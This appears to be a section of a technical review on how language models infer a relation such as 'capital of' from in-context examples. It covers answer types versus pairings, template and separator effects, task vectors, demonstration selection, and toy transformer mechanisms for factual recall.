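Whether a model recognises a relation or learns it on the spot, a list of bare examples offers two kinds of evidence about it. One is the type of the answers: Tokyo and Lima are cities, and no city is a currency. The other is the pairing, meaning which answer goes with which subject. The log likelihood of a demonstration splits exactly into these two parts:

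log p(y | task, x) = log p(y | task) + log [p(y | task, x) / p(y | task)]

The first term reflects how often the task produces the answer y across all subjects. The second reflects how much more probable y becomes given the subject x.

### Answer types and pairings

For "Japan → Tokyo", the output, Tokyo, is enough to decide between capital and currency. The world has about 200 capitals, so the capital of a randomly chosen country is Tokyo about once in 200 times, while its currency is never Tokyo. A model could make this choice using only the fact that Tokyo is a city.

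The relevant type can be narrower than "city". Ankara and Canberra are capitals, but neither is the largest city of any country, so they are evidence against "largest city of" even when the pairs are scrambled, as in "Turkey → Canberra, Australia → Ankara".

The pairing becomes necessary when relations share their answers. Huang and colleagues' example involves three people:

| Person | Birthplace | Workplace |
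|---|---|---|
| Jack | Boston | New York |
| Alice | New York | Boston |
| Bob | Chicago | San Francisco |

In the prompt "Jack → Boston, Alice → New York, Bob →", the relation is birthplace, so the answer is Chicago. Swapping the first two answers gives "Jack → New York, Alice → Boston, Bob →", where the relation is workplace and the answer is San Francisco. Both prompts contain the same people and cities, so a model can infer the relation from "Jack → Boston" only if it has learned where Jack was born and where he worked.

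In Huang and colleagues' formal version, every relation matches the same n subjects one-to-one with the same n answers. If all subjects are equally likely, each answer has a probability of 1/n under every relation, so the first term is the same for all of them. They also assume that no two relations agree on more than one subject, so two demonstrations always identify the relation. They point out that the relations in Vasudeva and colleagues' toy model instead have separate sets of answers, so the answers alone can reveal the relation.

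### Examples with the wrong pairing

If a model can recognise "capital of" from the type of answer alone, shuffling the capitals among the countries should do little harm. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) shuffled the answers in six tasks, including capitals, antonyms and past tenses. They tested each model only on queries it had answered correctly after ten correctly paired examples. With shuffled answers, Llama 2 70B got 52.3% of these queries right, compared with 8.2% without any examples. For GPT-J, the figures were 39.1% and 5.5%. Shuffled examples therefore gave between a third and a half of the benefit of correctly paired ones, though these averages don't show the result for capitals alone.

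In *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025) tested Gemma-2-2B on naming capitals and four other tasks. They changed the model's activations so that the final position of the prompt received information from mismatched pairs, such as France with London and Canada with Beijing. The model then failed on capitals and three of the other tasks, although many of its wrong answers were still of the right type, such as cities. It kept over 90% of its accuracy on the fifth task, naming an athlete's sport. The intervention altered only one route through the network, so it is not quite the same as mismatching the pairs in the prompt itself.

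Bayes' rule can explain why examples with the wrong capitals still lead a model to answer with a city. In the worked posterior, every relation gave the same probability to any wrong answer, so "Japan → Lima" would not favour "capital of" over "currency of". Suppose instead that "capital of" gives 0.9 to the right capital and divides the other 0.1 among the remaining 199 capitals, about 0.0005 each, while "currency of" gives any city 0.00001. "Japan → Lima" then favours "capital of" over "currency of" by 50 to 1. But a third relation, "name any capital", gives each capital 0.005 and is favoured over "capital of" by 10 to 1. After a few such pairs, a model should answer "Kenya →" with a capital, but not necessarily Nairobi.

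The task about athletes may be an exception because there are few common sports, so pairing an athlete with a random sport is often correct. Bakalova and colleagues suggest that tasks like this one explain why random labels sometimes barely reduce performance.

### Arrows, separators and template words

The arrow in the country prompt is the same whether the answers are capitals or currencies, so it doesn't indicate which relation to complete. A prompt that uses words instead, such as "Country: Japan, Capital: Tokyo", names the relation. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying and Analyzing Performance-Critical Tokens in Large Language Models*, measured how much models rely on such words in text classification. They divided the words in four-demonstration prompts into template words (such as "Article:" and "Answer:"), stopwords and punctuation, and content words. They then blocked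 the test input from attending to one group at a time, while leaving the labels visible.

The 33-billion-parameter Llama model averaged 81.6% accuracy over six datasets with nothing hidden. Hiding the content words lowered accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, hiding the stopwords by 4.3, and hiding the template words by 32.7. Deleting the content words from the prompt altogether reduced accuracy to 70.4%, so the content still mattered. The other positions had evidently already collected information from the content words by the time the model processed the test input.

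Bai and colleagues also changed the template words themselves. The table gives the average accuracy in per cent.

| Template words | OpenLlama 3B | Llama 7B | Llama 13B | Llama 33B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 58.0 | 74.8 | 70.4 | 81.6 |
| "Article:" and "Answer:" swapped | 57.8 | 49.8 | 63.7 | 73.2 |
| Same random strings in every example | 52.6 | 15.5 | 49.3 | 68.2 |
| New random strings in each example | 38.8 | 11.6 | 24.3 | 64.2 |

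Both the meaning of the words and their repetition help signal the relation. But the effect doesn't shrink steadily as models get larger, since performance dropped far more in the 7B model than in the 3B one.

Every prompt kept an instruction that named the task, such as classifying news articles into four listed categories, so these results are weaker evidence about how models infer a task than they seem. The template words probably did more to show where an answer belongs than to identify the task. When Bai and colleagues deleted all the template words, accuracy fell to zero for every model they tested this way, and putting back only the last one before the answer restored it.

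Bakalova and colleagues found that, in Gemma-2-2B, cutting off the information from all separators except the last did little harm to performance on their five tasks. They did this by substituting activations from prompts made of random words with the same separators, so the model could still detect the format. Bai and colleagues' masking removed the format information too, which could explain why the findings look different. Both results fit the view that arrows and separators mainly signal that the prompt is a list of pairs.

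In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) varied the character that separates the examples in prompts for Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, varied by as much as ±23%, and larger models were no more robust. Naming the separator in the prompt made the models more robust. Exam questions already make the task clear, so uncertainty about the relation is unlikely to have caused the variation.

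The format also affects how the model encodes the task. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) reports that task vectors taken from French prompts push a model towards French answers, such as French antonyms, and that vectors from multiple-choice prompts make it more likely to produce an opening bracket.

### The order and number of examples

Bakalova and colleagues found that Gemma-2-2B's representation of each demonstration depends on those before it, particularly the one immediately before. The simple form of Bayes' rule, by contrast, treats demonstrations as independent pieces of evidence. When they removed these links, so that the final position had to combine separately processed demonstrations, accuracy on capitals fell to less than 60% of its normal level. Gemma-2-2B processes text from left to right, so its representation of the first demonstration can't draw on later ones. This is a plausible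 source of order effects, although Bakalova and colleagues didn't test different orders.

The links matter even more when some examples are ambiguous. The past tense of "put" is also "put", so "put → put" fits both "past tense of" and copying. With seven such verbs among ten demonstrations, Gemma-2-2B still gave the right past tense 95% of the time. Without the links its accuracy was 56%, and most of its errors were copies. The three unambiguous verbs provided nearly all the signal. Replacing their activations with activations from a fully ambiguous prompt reduced accuracy to almost zero, while doing the same for the seven ambiguous verbs made little difference.

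This is roughly what Bayes' rule predicts, but simply adding up the evidence from each demonstration doesn't explain why accuracy also dropped sharply when the researchers took the activations of the unambiguous verbs from a prompt in which every verb was unambiguous. The model seems to give a demonstration that identifies the relation more weight when it has processed that demonstration alongside ambiguous ones.

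To measure how evidence builds up with more examples, Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, controlled exactly how informative the demonstrations were. They used three tasks: adding, subtracting or multiplying two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by 17. A fraction λ of the demonstrations used inputs on which the three tasks disagree, and the rest used (0, 0), for which all three give 0. Each answer was correct with a probability of 0.95. When the task is addition, each demonstration raises its log odds over either rival by an average of

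α = 5.41 · λ

If a quarter of the demonstrations are informative, four demonstrations bring as much evidence on average as one that is certain to be informative.

For an ideal learner, a single informative demonstration reduces the average probability of the two wrong tasks from 0.67 to 0.04. Small transformers that Tong and colleagues trained on these tasks needed many more demonstrations. Their error was 0.50 after one informative demonstration and 0.01 after 16. When only a quarter of the demonstrations were informative, their error was 0.29 after 16 and 0.05 after 64. As the theory predicts, the networks needed fewer demonstrations when more of them were informative, but they used only part of the available evidence.

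In real prompts, adding more examples can stop helping or reduce accuracy. In *Large Language Models Are Latent Variable Models*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023) tested a small GPT-3 model on eight classification datasets, using randomly chosen examples. Average accuracy rose between two and eight examples, then dropped slightly at 16.

### Instructions as evidence

An instruction such as "Name the capital" can enter Bayes' rule as one more factor:

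p(task | prompt) ∝ p(task) · p(instruction | task) · p(y₁ | task, x₁) · … · p(yₙ | task, xₙ)

In this form, examples can outweigh a conflicting instruction. Suppose the instruction is "Name the currency" but the demonstrations show capitals, and that this instruction is 1,000 times as likely when the task is currency as when it is capital. In the worked posterior, the prior odds of capital over currency are 6:1, and each capital shown multiplies them by 90. After the instruction and one capital, the odds are 0.54:1, so currency is still ahead. A second capital raises them to about 49:1.

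Adding demonstrations lowers the odds, however, if each one comes with its own misleading instruction of the same strength, written independently of the others. Each pair of instruction and demonstration then multiplies the odds by 90/1,000, or 0.09. Tong and colleagues generalise this contrast. In their theory, a single misleading instruction has a fixed total effect however often the prompt repeats it, so enough demonstrations can outweigh it. If the instructions vary, their effects accumulate, and more demonstrations help only if their evidence grows faster.

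A test of Qwen3-235B, a model from 2025, illustrated the contrast. The prompts contained up to 50 sums with the right totals but the wrong sign in place of the plus sign. When every sum had a multiplication sign, the model's confidence in the correct answer to a final sum was unstable at first but recovered as examples accumulated. When the wrong sign varied between examples, confidence stayed low and erratic. All the prompts ended with the same sum, so the result may not hold as clearly for other sums.

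#### Whether repeating an instruction adds evidence

Suppose "Name the capital" appears next to each of ten examples. The ten instructions are ten pieces of evidence about the task if ten people wrote them independently, but only one if a program copied a single person's instruction. Tong and colleagues tested whether a transformer can learn this distinction from its training data.

They used the three arithmetic tasks again, but now every demonstration was (0, 0) → 0. Since 0 + 0, 0 − 0 and 0 × 0 are all 0, the demonstrations fit all three tasks, and only the instructions indicated which one to perform. Each task gave a different answer to the queries. For (5, 2), for example, the answers are 7, 3 and 10. The instructions were short vectors instead of sentences. Each favoured one task over either of the others by 0.65 to 0.175, and had 64 versions that carried the same evidence, much like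 paraphrases.

The researchers trained small transformers on three kinds of prompt:

- All positions contained copies of one instruction.
- Several instructions, drawn independently for the same task, each appeared an equal number of times.
- Every position contained an independently drawn instruction.

Looking at one position at a time, the three training sets were statistically identical. They differed only in how the instructions within a prompt correlated with each other. In testing, Tong and colleagues replaced instructions for addition with instructions for subtraction and measured how far this shifted the log odds of the two answers. They then fitted the shift C to the number of positions N and the number of distinct instructions K:

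C = a + b_N · N + b_K · K

If a network treats copies as repeats of one message, b_N should be zero. It was statistically indistinguishable from zero in all three groups. The weight on distinct instructions, b_K, depended on the training data. It was 0.00003 (also indistinguishable from zero) for networks trained on copies, 0.00033 for those trained on several repeated instructions, and 0.00123 for those trained on independent ones. Networks with the same architecture therefore weighted the same prompt differently because of correlations in their training data.

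But the effect is tiny. By Bayes' rule, switching one independent instruction from addition to subtraction should shift the log odds by 2 · log(0.65/0.175), about 2.6. Even the largest measured weight is about two thousand times smaller. The experiment shows that training can determine whether extra instructions have any effect, but these networks gave them far too little weight. It is also weak evidence about how a large language model would treat ten copies of an English sentence.

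### Whether instructions and examples share an encoding

The Bayesian formula combines instructions and examples into one posterior, so a model might also combine them into one internal encoding of the task. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues, 2025) compared prompts such as "Map a country to its capital city: Q: Egypt A:" with prompts that gave only examples of capitals. The study covered about 50 simple tasks and mainly used Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters.

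Davidson and colleagues built on Todd and colleagues' method for finding function-vector heads, the attention heads whose output encodes the task. The method is to record each head's average output on good prompts, insert that average into a run on an uninformative prompt, and measure how much the probability of the right answer increases. The task vector is the sum of the average outputs of the heads with the largest increases. When the prompt presents the task through examples, the uninformative version has shuffled answers. For prompts that use an instruction, Davidson and colleagues replaced the instruction with random tokens, unrelated text or an instruction for another task.

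The method also produced working vectors from instructions. In the best models, adding one to a bare query raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50%. But these vectors came mostly from different attention heads than the vectors built from examples. The top 20 heads for each kind had seven in common in the 3-billion-parameter models and four in the 8-billion-parameter models. This overlap is still well above chance, since two random sets of 20 heads would share fewer than one on average.

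Adding both vectors usually worked better than adding either alone, which suggests that they carry different information. But in some models, adding the same vector twice did about as well, so part of the gain could come from a larger shift in one direction.

The two mechanisms also depend on later training to different degrees. Vectors from examples worked in base models, while vectors from instructions worked much better after instruction tuning. The attention heads involved in the two kinds of vectors overlapped no more after this tuning than before. Davidson and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning adds a second way of inferring the task instead of adapting the first.

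They acknowledge that their method could have missed a common encoding. Different heads might also send their evidence to the same place later in the network, so finding separate heads doesn't rule out a single posterior. Still, the results make it risky to assume that a monitor built to recognise a task from examples would also recognise it from an instruction.

### Choosing examples that make the relation clear

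If some demonstrations identify the task better than others, a user should choose those. Wang and colleagues turned this into an algorithm in 2023. It needs a small language model and labelled examples of several tasks:

1. Add ten new tokens per task to the small model's vocabulary. Train only their embeddings (the vectors that represent them), so that placing a task's tokens in the prompt helps the model predict labels for that task. The tokens then serve as a stand-in for the latent task.
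2. Show the model each candidate example on its own and measure how probable it makes the task's tokens, relative to those of the other tasks.
3. Use the highest-scoring examples as demonstrations for every query, including with larger models.

In the worked example, the posterior probability of "capital of" is 0.67 given only "France → Paris" and 0.99 given only "Turkey → Ankara", so the algorithm would rank the Turkey example higher.

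Testing every combination of examples would take too long, so Wang and colleagues scored candidates one at a time, assuming that they provide independent evidence. Under this assumption, and with equal priors for the tasks, the best set consists of the individually best examples. This simplification can fail when examples are redundant. For example, several examples like Turkey would all rule out "largest city", but none would rule out "seat of government".

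Wang and colleagues used GPT-2 large, which has under a billion parameters, to choose four examples from 100 candidates, then tested them with eight GPT-2 and GPT-3 models on eight classification datasets. Accuracy was on average 12.5% higher, in relative terms, than with random examples, and also higher than with examples chosen for their similarity to the query. The advantage over random examples disappeared when the researchers replaced the learned tokens with random ones from the vocabulary, so it depended on the tokens' training. The chosen examples also worked about equally well in any order on all but one dataset. The researchers suspect that order matters mainly when the examples are poorly chosen.

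They also tried the method on 200 school maths problems. With examples chosen by Llama 2 7B, that model's accuracy rose from 11.4% to 19.3%, and ChatGPT's rose from 76.5% to 81.2%, or only nine or ten more problems. The benefit probably had little to do with identifying the task, which is obvious from any maths problem. The chosen solutions contained more step-by-step deduction, so they may simply have been better examples to follow. The learned tokens can capture the format as well as the task, and we can't tell from the gains which of the two mattered.

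In 2026, Tong and colleagues tested the underlying principle on the newer Qwen3 models, asking for a sport associated with a country. One pool of demonstrations used distinctive national or traditional sports, and the other used sports that several rules could explain. Going from two to eight demonstrations raised Qwen3-235B's accuracy from 0.42 to 0.60 with the distinctive sports but lowered it from 0.27 to 0.20 with the ambiguous ones. The drop suggests that the ambiguous examples drew the model towards another rule, perhaps "most popular sport", in addition to providing less evidence.

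On a second task, about people, identifying demonstrations were again better at every number of demonstrations tested. But for Qwen3-235B, accuracy fell from 0.94 with two identifying demonstrations to 0.85 with eight. Tong and colleagues prepared the two pools in advance, so they didn't test whether an algorithm like Wang and colleagues' could still find the better demonstrations for models of this size.

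## How small transformers infer a relation and recall the answer

In a large model, it is hard to separate inferring the relation from recalling the fact, because nobody knows exactly which facts the model has stored or how they were worded in its training data. Researchers can control both by training a small transformer on artificial facts. In 2026, Vasudeva et al. and Huang et al. used such models to study prompts like "Japan → Tokyo, Kenya → Nairobi, Peru →", where the model has to recall the answer from its weights. Each group found a different mechanism, mostly because they made opposite assumptions about whether relations share answers.

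### Stored facts as an associative memory

Both studies treat stored facts as an associative memory, a matrix or small network that turns the vector for one item into the vector for an item linked to it. Let e_x be the vector for country x and u_y the vector for capital y. A single matrix can store all the capitals:

W = Σ over countries x of u_capital(x) · e_xᵀ

Multiplying it by the vector for Peru gives

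W · e_Peru = Σ over countries x of u_capital(x) · (e_x · e_Peru)

The product e_x · e_Peru is one when x is Peru and close to zero when x is any other country, so the result is close to the vector for Lima. The model then outputs the token whose vector best matches the result.

In *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024) calculated how many associations such a memory can store. If the vectors have d entries and are perpendicular, W can store only d associations. Random vectors overlap a little, but the resulting errors are small enough for W to store d² associations, or one per parameter, up to a logarithmic factor. An MLP layer has a similar capacity.

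Recalling a fact such as Peru's capital requires both the subject, Peru, and the relation, "capital". In one of Nichani and colleagues' constructions, attention heads that read the relation add a point to every answer the relation can have, and heads that read the subject add a point to every answer that belongs to the subject. For Peru and "capital", Lima scores 2, Tokyo and the sol (Peru's currency) score 1 each, and the yen scores 0. The researchers also trained simplified models on such facts, and the models went through a stage in which they used the relation and ignored the subject. At that stage, a model completing a sentence about the capital of France would name a random country's capital, which the researchers regard as a form of hallucination.

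### Facts the model cannot reach from a list

Nichani and colleagues' prompts name the relation, but Vasudeva and colleagues removed that cue at test time. Each of their pretraining texts is about one of 256 subjects. It gives the subject's name, then 80 filler tokens, then one of the subject's eight attributes, and repeats this pattern five times with randomly chosen attributes. Some of these passages contain only filler. A separate Markov chain generates the filler for each type of attribute, so how often one filler token follows another indicates the type. A similar text about countries would be entirely about Peru, with one style of wording before "Lima" and another before "sol".

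When trained on these texts, a transformer with two layers and one attention head per layer first learned to predict answers of the right type, then the exact answers.

The model's accuracy on bare pairs without filler was close to zero until fine-tuning on half of the subjects (128) taught it to complete pairs for the other half too. To test whether the model had only needed to get used to the format, Vasudeva and colleagues instead fine-tuned it on text that kept between one and five filler tokens before each answer. That little filler doesn't reliably reveal the type, so the model had to rely on the earlier answers in the text. After this training it could also complete bare pairs, a format it had never seen, and it needed about as many subjects as when it was fine-tuned on bare pairs directly. The model had failed on bare pairs because it had not learned to use earlier answers as evidence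 about the next one.

Models did better after fine-tuning if pretraining had included more subjects, longer filler, or filler that differed more between types.

### Steering the small model

Vasudeva and colleagues tested whether the fine-tuned model represents the relation by comparing the output of its second attention layer across prompts. At the last position, prompts for the same relation produced similar vectors, and vectors for different relations separated more clearly as demonstrations were added, up to a point. The first layer's outputs did not group by relation.

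They then changed the vector. For each relation they averaged the second layer's attention output over many prompts. During a run on a prompt for one relation, say capital, they replaced that output with a blend:

(1 − β) · v_capital + β · v_currency

As β rose from 0 to 1, the answer for the new relation rose in the model's ranking and the original answer fell. In the country example, the prompt would still list capitals, but the model's answer would shift from Lima towards sol. When the filler for different types had been less distinct in pretraining, the switch required a much larger β.

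The averaged vectors come from prompts with many different queries, so they can carry little information specific to Peru. The query's own vector presumably reaches the output through the residual stream, which the intervention leaves in place. This matches the separation between relation and query that Hendel and colleagues proposed for large models.

### Two heads working on Peru

To describe the mechanism exactly, Vasudeva and colleagues simplified the model to a single attention layer without an MLP. They also changed the prompts so that an explicit relation token, such as "capital", indicates the relation instead of the filler's statistics. This token is placed at random among meaningless filler. Two heads produce the answer, and a third handles the filler.

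After pretraining, the relation head reads the relation token and adds 1 to the score of every answer of that relation. The subject head reads the subject and subtracts 1 from the score of every answer that does not belong to that subject. Both heads fail on the prompt "Japan → Tokyo, Kenya → Nairobi, Peru →". The prompt has no relation token, so the relation head contributes nothing. The subject head spreads its attention evenly over Japan, Kenya and Peru, so every answer that belongs to one of the three countries gets the same score.

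Fine-tuning makes the subject head concentrate on the last subject, Peru, and makes the relation head read the answers in the prompt, Tokyo and Nairobi, and add 1 to every answer of the same type.

| Candidate | Relation head | Subject head | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lima | +1 | 0 | 1 |
| sol | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tokyo | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| yen | 0 | −1 | −1 |

Lima has the highest total because it is the only candidate that is both a capital and Peruvian. Every candidate's total is one point lower than in Nichani and colleagues' construction. Because this difference is the same for all candidates, the odds between them don't change, and the best answer is the same in both constructions. The constructions differ only in how candidates compare with other tokens, such as filler.

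The heads of a trained three-head model closely matched the construction in where they read and what they added to the output. But Vasudeva and colleagues note that a different random initialisation can lead to a mechanism more like Nichani and colleagues'. There is therefore better evidence that these models combine a relation signal with a subject signal than that they use subtraction to do so.

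Because the relation head uses only the answers, the construction also predicts some mistakes. Swapping Tokyo and Nairobi in the prompt would change nothing, since the head doesn't track which country each belongs to. If the prompt contained three capitals and one currency, the head would average them, adding 0.75 to each capital and 0.25 to each currency. Lima would then score 0.75 and sol 0.25, in proportion to the demonstrations, much as Xiong and colleagues observed in larger models.

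### How fine-tuning rewires the relation head

The relation head has to learn where to read and what to do with the answers it finds there. Vasudeva and colleagues show that it learns these one after the other, which they call a two-step cascade.

At the start of fine-tuning, the head's output matrix responds only to relation tokens. A bare prompt contains none, so shifting the head's attention between tokens does not change the prediction, and the gradient for its attention weights is zero. The output matrix can still learn, because the head's attention is spread over the whole prompt, including the answers, and the correct completion is always of the same type as those answers. In the first gradient step, the matrix therefore begins to link each answer to the others of its type, for example Tokyo to Lima. Attending to Tokyo then helps to predict Lima, so in the second step the attention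 weights receive a useful gradient and shift towards the answers.

Vasudeva and colleagues prove that one or two steps for each matrix can give perfect accuracy on all subjects, including those left out of fine-tuning. The proof starts from the idealised pretrained heads and holds the subject head's stored facts fixed, so it shows that the model can acquire the ability without changing those facts. Ordinary fine-tuning might still change them.

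The proof also assumes that every possible answer appears during fine-tuning. In the main experiments, seven of the eight attribute types had only 32 possible values for 256 subjects. If the values were assigned at random, 128 subjects would cover about 98% of them. The assumption is less likely to hold for capitals, because nearly every country has its own. If fine-tuning left out Peru, Lima would never appear as an answer, so the relation head would not learn to add its point, and Lima would tie with sol at zero.

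An experiment supports this: with the number of fine-tuning subjects fixed at 32 or 64, accuracy on held-out subjects rose with the number of distinct answers the model had seen. The model therefore succeeds on held-out subjects partly because subjects often share attribute values. A larger model with richer word vectors might recognise Lima as a capital without having seen it in a list, but the two-head construction cannot.

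Perfect recall after pretraining doesn't guarantee that the heads are well organised. Models pretrained on 256 and 2,048 subjects both recalled their facts perfectly, but the 2,048-subject model's heads resembled the construction less, and it did worse on held-out subjects after fine-tuning.

### When relations share their answers

The relation head would be useless for "Jack → Boston, Alice → New York, Bob →", because it would add 1 to every city's score. In Huang and colleagues' task, where all relations share their answers, the hardest relation to rule out is one that swaps the two answers in the prompt. In this example, the true relation is birthplace, and the hardest to rule out is workplace, because Jack works in New York and Alice in Boston.

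The researchers' model has one attention head followed by an MLP that they built by hand to store the facts. For each related subject and answer, one unit in the MLP detects the pair and outputs the relation or relations between them. The unit for Jack and Boston outputs "birthplace", and the unit for Jack and New York outputs "workplace". Other units take a subject and a relation and return the answer.

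At the end of the prompt, the attention head passes the MLP a weighted sum of the token vectors. Let v₁, v₂, v₃ and v₄ be the weights on Jack, Boston, Alice and New York, and v₅ the weight on Bob. Each unit adds the weights of its two tokens and squares the result, so the scores are

birthplace: (v₁ + v₂)² + (v₃ + v₄)² + v₅²

workplace: (v₁ + v₄)² + (v₃ + v₂)² + v₅²

Bob contributes only v₅² to each because neither of his cities is in the prompt. When the brackets are expanded, the single squares cancel and the products remain:

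birthplace − workplace = 2v₁v₂ + 2v₃v₄ − 2v₁v₄ − 2v₂v₃ = 2(v₁ − v₃)(v₂ − v₄)

The units must square their inputs, because if they only added them, both relations would score v₁ + v₂ + v₃ + v₄ + v₅ and no choice of attention could separate them. The table shows the results of different weights when Bob's weight is zero. Its last column covers a third relation, which also links Jack with Boston but links Alice with a different city.

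| Weights on Jack, Boston, Alice, New York | Birthplace | Workplace | Agrees on Jack only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.375 |
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 | 0.556 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

With equal attention, the model cannot distinguish birthplace from workplace, because the MLP receives the same unordered collection of two people and two cities for both relations. Putting more weight on Jack and Boston than on Alice and New York marks Jack and Boston as a pair, a pattern Huang and colleagues call pairwise attention. But a model that attends only to Jack and Boston can't rule out other relations for which Jack's answer is Boston. Among weights with this pattern, those in the last row maximize the smaller of the two margins.

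The model divides the scores by a temperature before it converts them into probabilities, so small margins like these can produce large odds. At a temperature of 0.05, which Huang and colleagues used in some experiments, the margin of 0.18 in the second row gives odds of about 37 to 1 for birthplace over workplace. The margin of 0.02 over the third relation gives odds of only 1.5 to 1.

### Getting off the saddle point

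Huang and colleagues analysed training in most detail for three subjects, three answers and all six ways of matching them. The head starts with equal attention on all six tokens, including Bob and the end marker, and all six relations have equal scores. Training first removes attention from Bob, because attending to him raises the scores of relations that would give him Boston or New York. This leaves weights of 0.25 on the four tokens other than Bob and the end marker. Birthplace and workplace now tie for the highest score, so the model is right half the time.

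Training would stall here because the gap between the two relations is a product of two differences, v₁ − v₃ and v₂ − v₄, and both are zero. Changing only one of them leaves the product at zero, so the gradient gives no direction to move in. The loss falls if both differences grow together with the same sign, so this is a saddle point, not a minimum. Huang and colleagues add a small random perturbation to the weights, after which gradient descent increases the imbalance. For a given sum, the product of the two differences is largest when they are equal, so the weights on a subject and its answer converge. By symmetry, which demonstration gets more attention depends only on chance.

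With more subjects, the proof relies on a low temperature and a different training schedule. The attention weights stay closer to uniform, with less extra weight on one pair, but the final answers are still at least 99% accurate. The number of training prompts required grows only as a power of the logarithm of the number of subjects.

In experiments, eight training prompts were often enough for the model to identify relations accurately in new prompts. So few were enough because the MLP already contained the facts and could already identify a relation from a subject and an answer. Fine-tuning only had to adjust where the head attends. In the theoretical version, where it attends depends only on position, so whatever the model learns from Jack also applies to people it hasn't seen. The relation head in Vasudeva and colleagues' construction, by contrast, has to learn about each answer separately.

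The hand-built memory is the most artificial part of this study. To test whether it was necessary, Huang and colleagues pretrained the whole network to fill in the missing member of a fact from the other two, then froze the MLP and fine-tuned the attention. The pairwise pattern appeared again with both two and three demonstrations. But this pretraining explicitly taught the network to name the relation between a subject and an answer. Ordinary text about Jack and Boston usually states the relation, so it gives a model much less training in inferring relations.

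### The relation as an intermediate step

Huang and colleagues also make the task easier by training their model to name the relation before it answers. The model first outputs "birthplace" and then, with that word added to its input, outputs "Chicago". The training loss penalises errors in both outputs.

Without the first output, their one-layer model can't solve the task. With three subjects, they prove that no matter how the model distributes its attention, its accuracy in answering directly is at most one third, the same as guessing. The MLP runs only once. Given Jack, Boston, Alice, New York and Bob, it can return the relation, but it would need the relation as an input to return Bob's birthplace. Each of the three answers is correct for Bob under some relation, so all three get the same score.

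Once "birthplace" is in the sequence, the head attends to Bob, the residual stream supplies the relation, and the unit that stores both then outputs Chicago. In the experiments, this step was always correct.

A user who types a list of countries and capitals provides no such intermediate step, and the model normally answers without naming the relation. A deeper transformer could in principle infer the relation in earlier layers and retrieve the fact in later ones, before its first output token. Huang and colleagues' result concerns a one-layer network, so it doesn't rule this out, but it does suggest why the two-step solution might be hard to learn when only the final answer is supervised.

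### Adding a task vector to the query

Bu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Provable In-Context Vector Arithmetic via Retrieving Task Concepts*, had already analysed a third mechanism, in which the model finds a vector for the relation and adds it to the query. The facts are then in the geometry of the word vectors. In country terms, their assumptions amount to

Peru = 0.1 · c + p

Lima = c + p

where c is a direction shared by all capitals and p, perpendicular to it, identifies Peru. If attention extracts c from the demonstrations, adding it to the vector for Peru gives 1.1c + p. Compared with word vectors scaled to the same length, this sum matches Lima best (1.48), followed by Peru itself (1.10). Bu and colleagues allow only two values per relation, p and −p, so the single wrong capital would be c − p, which scores 0.07.

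Bu and colleagues' main result, on training data, at first seems to contradict Vasudeva and colleagues. A model trained from scratch on lists of pairs, the same format as the test, never stopped making errors, and in a simulation its test error stayed at about 0.2. A model trained on questions that name the relation, each followed by its answer, reached zero error on those lists. They trace the failure to features of individual words. From lists of pairs, the model learns to extract a mixture of c and vectors like p from the demonstrations, and the unwanted part interferes when the model adds the mixture to the query.

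The two studies probably disagree because they make different assumptions about the vectors for the answers. In Bu and colleagues' data, the vector for Lima contains c, the vector that stands for the relation in a question. A model that has learned to pick c out of questions can therefore pick it out of Tokyo or Lima without further training. In Vasudeva and colleagues' simplified model, the token for the relation and the tokens for its answers have unrelated vectors, so fine-tuning on lists has to create the link between them. Their model has also learned its facts before fine-tuning starts, whereas Bu and colleagues' list-trained model starts from random weights.

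Bu and colleagues present their theory as an explanation of some tasks with single-token answers, not of factual recall in general. They assume that the vectors for a country and its capital share an identifying component, so recall takes almost no computation. A short calculation can turn "Peru" into "Lima" in this way only if earlier training has given the two vectors that shared component.

| | Vasudeva and colleagues | Huang and colleagues | Bu and colleagues |
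|---|---|---|---|
| Answers of different relations | Separate sets | The same set | Marked by a direction for each relation |
| Evidence for the relation | Type of the answers | Which subject goes with which answer | Shared component of the answers |
| Location of the facts | Attention head | MLP | Word vectors |
| Way of reaching the answer | Two heads add their scores | Relation first, then answer | Task vector plus query |
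| Successful training | Pretraining, then several subjects per text | Fine-tuning with the relation supervised | Questions that name the relation |

A model can distinguish capital from currency by the type of answer alone, so the two-head mechanism or vector addition would work. Capital and largest city are harder to distinguish, because many cities belong to both sets and a pair such as "Japan → Tokyo" fits both relations. Pairwise attention matters for relations such as birthplace and workplace, which have almost the same set of answers but pair them with people differently. A large model encounters all these cases and may well use more than one mechanism.

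### Why pretraining alone failed

GPT-3 completed prompts of demonstrations without any fine-tuning, so Vasudeva and colleagues' finding that pretraining is insufficient doesn't hold for language models in general. Larger models still make errors on such lists. In *From Unstructured Data to In-Context Learning*, Wibisono and Wang (2024) gave Llama 2 six countries with their capitals, three of which were not their country's largest city. The model named the right capital for 96% of the queries whose capital was also the largest city, but for only 58% of the others. Both figures are far above the near-zero accuracy of the pretrained toy model.

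The most obvious difference is the pretraining text. Each artificial text covers one subject, so Tokyo and Lima never appear as capitals in the same context. Inferring the relation from earlier answers also wouldn't improve the model's predictions, because the filler always reveals the relation and each attribute is drawn independently of the last. Web text contains tables, lists and paragraphs that go through several countries in turn, where recognizing that the previous answers were capitals helps predict the next one.

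Wibisono and Wang's toy experiments support this explanation. They trained a much simpler model, which predicts each word from an average of the other words in its sentence and ignores their order. Its vocabulary included ten countries and the capital and currency of each. When half of the training sentences contained two country–capital pairs or two country–currency pairs and the rest contained none, the model always chose the right relation in test prompts. When no training sentence contained more than one pair, it did no better than chance.

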